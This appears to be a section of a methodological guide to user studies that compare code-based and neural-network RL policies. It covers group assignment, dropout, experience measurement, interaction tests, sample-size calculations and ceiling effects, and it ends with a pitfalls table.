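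Automatic scores can't show whether people understand code better than networks, because the answer would depend on which score is used. Trees do better on running time, networks can do better on size, and a network might do better than both trees and linear policies on Cognitive Complexity. Automatic scores also can't show that a particular operator understands a particular controller, because a program gets the same score whoever reads it.

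Screening also becomes less reliable the harder a search optimises the score. A search that minimises leaves can use weighted sums to make each test more complex, and one that minimises bytes can shorten every name to a single letter. Researchers could guard against this by testing people on a sample of the policies the search produces, including some with very good scores. If people do no better with the best-scoring policies than with the rest, the score is no longer useful for that search.

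## Comparing groups of participants fairly

Suppose a researcher recruits programmers to read a policy as code and members of the public to watch a neural network carry out the same policy. The programmers correctly predict 80% of its actions and the public 60%. The code may have helped, but programmers may also be better at this kind of puzzle and might have scored 80% by watching the network too. The researcher can't tell from these scores whether the code helped.

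User studies are still the exception in explainable reinforcement learning, with 55 among the 238 works in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Software engineers have spent much longer testing how people read code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviews 95 such studies from 1979 to 2019, and most of the problems it describes would also affect a comparison between code and networks.

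### Recruitment and assignment

Recruiting everyone from one pool and randomly assigning each person to a format fixes the problem in the opening example. If the pool contains only programmers, the result won't cover operators who can't program. Programmers are also expensive and hard to recruit. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study that offered 100 euros and got only 40 of 1,600 computer science students to take part.

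Assignment can be biased even when all participants come from a single pool. If a researcher gives the code to the first 20 volunteers and the network to the next 20, the code group may be keener because its members volunteered earlier. Assigning formats from a random list instead takes no extra work. If participants come from two sources, such as the students and Prolific workers in *xSRL* (2024), the researcher should randomise within each source. Otherwise, most of the students could get the same format.

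Random assignment can still leave small groups lopsided. If 10 of 20 participants are programmers and chance splits the 20 into two groups of 10, one group will get at least seven of the programmers 18% of the time. The researcher can prevent this by dividing the programmers and the others separately, so that each group gets five of each. Wyrich and colleagues found 25 experiments with a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version, and only six balanced the groups by experience or skill. Balancing requires the researcher to measure experience before assigning anyone, and it guarantees balance only on what they measured.

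### Unequal training or time

People reading an unfamiliar programming language need a lesson, while people watching a video need hardly any instruction. If the lesson uses examples from the task, the code group also gets extra practice at it. Without a lesson, low scores in that group may just mean that people couldn't read the notation.

One remedy is to give both groups the same total time, including training, and let the video group use the spare minutes to watch more of the policy. This tests what people can learn in a fixed time, such as half an hour. Another remedy is to train everyone until they pass a quiz, which tests how well they understand a policy once they can read the format. Both remedies make sessions longer, and the quiz may remove more people from one group than from the other.

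Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that helpful editor features put people who don't know them at a disadvantage. Removing the features makes the groups more equal but the work less realistic. He also notes that people often take longer on the first task or two while they learn what to do. Researchers can treat those tasks as practice, but they then lose a few answers per person.

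### Dropout

Feitelson warns that participants who do badly may get discouraged and leave, so that only the more successful ones reach the last questions. This can reverse a comparison if one format is more discouraging than the other.

Suppose 100 people start with the program and another 100 with the network. In both groups, half are strong readers who get 80% of questions right and half are weak readers who get 40%, so the true average is 60%. Everyone in the program group finishes, but 30 of the weak readers in the network group give up. The 70 who remain average 69%, so the network appears easier to understand.

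Researchers should report dropout separately for each format and show how much the missing participants could change the result. In this example, the network group scores 48% if every missing answer is counted as wrong and 78% if every one is counted as right. The true figure lies in this range, but the range is too wide to show which format is better. It is therefore worth preventing dropout with shorter sessions or a payment for finishing. However, payment may lead participants to persist with a format they would otherwise abandon, as may have happened in the worksheet experiment.

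Excluding people after assignment can have the same effect as dropout. The risk was lower in the worksheet experiment because everyone whose answers were excluded had used all three models. In a between-subjects experiment, the researcher should screen people before assigning them and apply the same rules to every group.

### Carry-over between formats

A within-subjects design, in which each person sees every format, avoids unequal groups. But someone who has read a program may remember the policy when they watch the video. Suppose people would correctly predict 70% of actions with the program and 60% with the video if they saw only one. Reading the program first raises their later video score to 70%, but watching the video first doesn't help with the program. If half the participants see each format first, the average video score is 65%, and the program's measured advantage shrinks from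 10 points to five.

Varying the order of the formats, or counterbalancing, cancels out ordinary practice and tiredness, but not a one-sided effect like this. To remove this carry-over, the researcher can use a different policy with each format and rotate the pairings across participants, but this requires more policies of similar difficulty. Analysing only the first format each person saw also removes carry-over, but it discards half the data when there are two formats. Wyrich and colleagues found that only 45 of 69 within-subjects experiments randomised or counterbalanced their tasks.

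### Measuring programming experience

Programming experience matters most in this comparison because only one format requires people to read code. In the driving study, the program's advantage seemed to depend on that experience. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, collected 49 pieces of evidence on whether experience affects how well people understand code. They judged that 37 supported an effect, including all 11 they rated as strong, and 12 contradicted it.

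Evidence on program length suggests why a single average across beginners and experts can mislead. Six studies found that length affected understanding and seven did not. All six included students, while every study that used only experts found no effect. Length may therefore hinder beginners but barely affect experts, although 13 studies are too few to be sure.

Many researchers measure experience in years, which is easy to ask about but a weak guide to skill. Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues, in *Measuring Programming Experience*, gave 128 German students a questionnaire and then 40 minutes to solve 10 tasks, mostly working out what Java code does. They then compared the questionnaire with the number of correct answers:

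| What students reported | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|
| Own experience, from 1 to 10 | 0.539 |
| Experience compared with classmates | 0.403 |
| Years of programming | 0.359 |
| Years on larger projects, such as in a company | 0.004 |

Only 70 students answered the best-performing question because of a technical fault. Few second-year students have much professional experience, so the last question might work better among professionals. But *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People who rated their programming ability higher were more accurate about what code does and what it outputs, while years of Java experience showed no significant relationship with accuracy. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) also recommends self-ratings, together with measures of how eager people are to learn.

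Self-ratings are less trustworthy when people can get a paid place in a study by claiming skill. People may also honestly count spreadsheets or web pages as programming. Danilova and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 129 people who said they could program. Only 33 correctly answered what a few lines of pseudo-code would print ("hello world" backwards).

The researchers later tried this question on known groups, and 47 of 50 programmers answered correctly, compared with 7 of 100 people recruited as non-programmers. If the question is used to screen applicants and half of them can program, about 93% of those who pass will be programmers, but if only one in ten can, the figure falls to 60%. People in this trial could also answer "I don't know", whereas someone who wants the money would guess. Several questions work better than one, and each took less than 100 seconds on average, so a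 short screening test takes a few minutes per applicant.

Such a test can't separate competent programmers from excellent ones. Danilova and colleagues also describe a test of Java skill, which took two days. A practical compromise is to ask everyone to rate their own skill and answer a few code-reading questions before assignment, then balance the groups by the combined result. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, warns that if the skill test resembles the experiment, the results may show only that people who do well on one also do well on the other. A close resemblance helps when balancing groups, but it weakens any claim that general programming skill explains who benefits from code.

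Researchers who want distinct groups can compare novices with people who have programmed professionally for at least five years and leave out everyone in between, an approach Feitelson recounts from earlier work. This avoids calling final-year students "experts", which some studies do, but it wastes recruits, and researchers learn nothing about the people left out.

Participants can also differ in how well they know the task. A factory planner, for example, may already know the standard dispatching rules. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies of explanations, of which 57 reported what participants knew about the subject and only 34 reported what they knew about AI. When a study doesn't report this knowledge, readers can't check whether its groups were comparable.

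### Whether code helps programmers more

A researcher may want to know if a program helps programmers more than it helps other people. Here are some invented results, with one prediction per person and 40 people in each cell:

| Participants | Correct with program | Correct with video | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 30 (75%) | 21 (52.5%) | 22.5 points | 0.03 |
| Others | 26 (65%) | 21 (52.5%) | 12.5 points | 0.25 |

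It is tempting to conclude that code helps programmers but not others. Yet the program was ahead in both groups, and the p-values don't compare one lead with the other. To do that, subtract the two differences:

22.5 - 12.5 = 10 points

The standard errors of the two differences are about 10.5 and 10.9 points, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(10.5² + 10.9²), or about 15.1 points. The gap is two thirds of its standard error (p ≈ 0.51), so chance could easily have produced it. This calculation tests the interaction, meaning how much the effect of the format depends on experience.

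The data don't show that the groups benefit equally, either. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about -20 to 40 points, so programmers might benefit much more than others or much less.

Medical researchers often make the same mistake with drugs that seem to work in only some patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, therefore recommends testing whether the effects differ between groups, instead of whether one of them is significant. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those 35 used such a test, called an interaction test.

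With right-or-wrong answers, researchers often test the interaction with logistic regression, here used as a statistical analysis and not as a model for participants to read:

```
log odds of a correct answer =
    a + b*code + c*programmer + d*code*programmer
```

"Code" is 1 for people who read the program and 0 for the others, and "programmer" is 1 for programmers and 0 for non-programmers. The difference in the effect of code between the two groups is *d*.

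This analysis compares odds, so it can give a different answer from subtracting percentages. An increase from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while an increase from 85% to 95% more than triples them. If one group made the first improvement and another group made the second, there would be a large interaction on the odds scale even though both groups gained 10 percentage points. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses this problem in medical trials. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

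### How many people and answers are enough

Suppose the true accuracy is 75% with a program and 60% with a video, and each person answers one question. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 - m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p) + q(1 - q))]² / (p - q)²

Here *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.60, and *m* is their average, 0.675. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power:

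n = (1.96 × 0.662 + 0.84 × 0.654)² / 0.15² ≈ 152

The experiment therefore needs about 304 people in total, and more if some drop out. The median sample in the studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed was 34 people. According to the formula, a study with 17 people per group and one question per person could detect only a difference as large as 60% against 98%. Many of those studies could detect smaller differences because they asked each person several questions or showed everyone all the versions.

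Small samples are still common. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of 14, 14 and 10 people, which had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large. For one comparison, it had to be at least 0.86 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in one group ahead of about 80% of the other. The researchers reasonably call their work exploratory.

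Detecting an interaction takes many more people. Suppose code raises programmers' accuracy by 15 points and doesn't help anyone else, so the interaction is also 15 points. Dividing the 304 people into programmers and others halves the number of people in each comparison, which doubles the variance of each difference. Subtracting one difference from the other doubles the variance again, so the researcher needs four times as many people, or about 1,216.

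That figure assumes equal numbers of programmers and others. If only one participant in five is a programmer, as in the driving study, the required sample rises to about 1,900. Doubling the size of the interaction cuts the required sample to a quarter. This agrees with the rough rule in *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention* that an interaction twice as large as the main effect needs no extra participants.

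Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it seems. Someone who misreads a program once is likely to misread it again, so their answers partly repeat the same information. If 20 people each answer 10 questions and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the 200 answers are worth:

200 / (1 + (10 - 1) × 0.2) = 200 / 2.8 ≈ 71 independent answers

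Doubling the number of questions raises the effective sample size to only 83, while doubling the number of people raises it to 143. Treating all 200 answers as independent will make the result look more certain than it is. Researchers can instead use a statistical model that allows for differences between people, or compare each person's average score. Both methods will give wider margins of error.

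Earlier experiments suggest that 0.2 is a realistic correlation between answers from the same participant. In the worksheet experiment, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.24 between each person's two answers about the tree. In the experiment on robot specifications, participants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but chance alone would have produced only about nine. That implies a correlation of about 0.13, which would make the 1,860 answers equivalent to about 380 independent ones.

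To detect a difference between average scores of 75% and 60% with 10 questions per person, a between-subjects experiment would need about 43 people in each group. A within-subjects experiment with five questions per format could use about 25 people in total, because subtracting one of a person's scores from the other cancels out their general ability. This smaller number is enough only if seeing one format doesn't affect how people do on the other, and if the format helps everyone by about the same amount.

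### Sampling policies and test states

Testing more participants can't make up for testing only one policy. Suppose code improves predictions by an average of 10 points across the policies of interest, with a standard deviation of 15 points between policies. If the benefits follow a bell curve, code would be worse than the alternative for about one policy in four. A researcher who happened to choose one of those policies could test thousands of people and become very certain of a result that doesn't hold for most policies. With nine policies chosen at random, the standard error due to the choice of policies would be about 5 points.

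Feitelson describes how much results can vary between programs. In an experiment he ran with Avidan, people read six real functions with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the functions, the original names didn't significantly reduce the time people took, and only people reading those names, which turned out to be misleading, made mistakes. Someone who had tested only those three functions might have concluded that real names are useless or harmful.

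The driving study used one policy and four video clips, so its ranking of formats may apply only to them. Code-reading experiments usually have more variety but rarely choose their material at random. According to Wyrich and colleagues, the median experiment used nine pieces of code, 34 experiments used five or fewer, and only five studies reported random sampling.

Some studies of learned policies have included more than one policy. Each of the three studies in *xSRL* used three agents. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), which examines what people infer from watching an agent learn, added a second task and another learning algorithm to see whether earlier findings still held. Testing two or three policies can show that a result doesn't hold for all of them, but that is too few to estimate how much results vary between policies.

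A better method is to define the policies of interest, such as all those that a training method produces on five tasks, and sample from them at random. The researcher should sample test states the same way, including some rare ones. Different participants can see different policies and states, so the number of participants doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of policies and states. Most of the extra work is in preparing and checking the material. The analysis must treat policies and states as samples, as it does participants.

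### Multiple tests and preregistration

Comparing each pair of four formats takes six tests. A researcher who does this for accuracy, time and ratings, separately for programmers and non-programmers, runs 36 tests. Even if the formats were all equally good, about two of those tests would be expected to fall below p = 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

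The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With six comparisons, each p-value must be below about 0.008, and detecting a difference between 75% and 60% takes about 235 people per group instead of 152. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids the need for extra participants, but the other results are then only suggestions for later experiments.

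Researchers who preregister a study publish their main comparison, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis before collecting data. *Can you see how I learn?* preregistered a larger study to check findings from an earlier one. Preregistering takes time and limits later changes, though researchers can still run other analyses if they label them as exploratory. A preregistered study can still be badly designed or make an unfair comparison.

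### Questions that are too easy

If nearly everyone gets a question right, no format can do much better than another. This is called a ceiling effect. In *Code Comprehension Confounders* (2021), comprehension scores averaged 17.3 and the highest was 19. The researchers saw no strong relationship between experience and scores, but skilled participants had little room to score above the average.

Easy questions also increase the number of participants a study needs. Suppose half of the test states are so obvious that everyone predicts them correctly, and accuracy on the rest is 75% with the program and 60% with the video. Overall accuracy is then 87.5% with the program and 80% with the video. If each person answers one randomly chosen question, the researcher needs about 379 people per group, compared with 152 if the obvious states are left out.

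A ceiling effect can also create a false interaction. If programmers already get 95% right from the video, the program can add at most five points to their score, even if it adds 15 to everyone else's. Code would then appear to help non-programmers more.

Researchers can try the questions on a few people beforehand and replace any question that almost everyone gets right or almost everyone gets wrong. They should do this without looking at which format scores higher, and recruit new people for the main experiment. A test made up of states where the policy is hard to predict shows differences between the formats more clearly, but its scores will understate how well people predict the policy in ordinary use.

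### Pitfalls, signs and remedies

| Pitfall | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers get code and the public get the network | Groups come from different sources | Recruit one pool and assign people at random |
| Assignment follows sign-up order, class or choice | No description of a random method | Use a random list, separately for each source |
| Small groups differ by chance | One group has more programmers or higher pretest scores | Balance by experience before assignment |
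| One format gets more training or time | Instructions or session lengths differ | Equalise total time, or train everyone to the same standard |
| People abandon one format more often | Numbers at the start and end differ by format | Report dropout by format and show best and worst cases |
| One format teaches people about the next | Scores depend on which format came first | Counterbalance, use different policies, or analyse first formats only |
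| People overstate their programming skill | Self-described programmers fail a simple question | Add a short skills test before assignment |
| "Significant among programmers, not among others" | Two separate p-values and no interaction test | Test the difference between the two effects |
| Too few people | Wide confidence intervals that include large effects in both directions | Calculate the sample size in advance |
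| Repeated answers counted as independent | The analysis uses the number of answers as the sample size | Allow for differences between people |
| One policy or a handful of states | The advantage disappears with new material | Sample several policies and many states |
| Many tests but few reported | A main result that the original plan doesn't mention | Preregister one main comparison and correct the rest |
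| Questions too easy or too hard | Scores bunch near the maximum or near chance | Try out the questions and replace the extreme ones |
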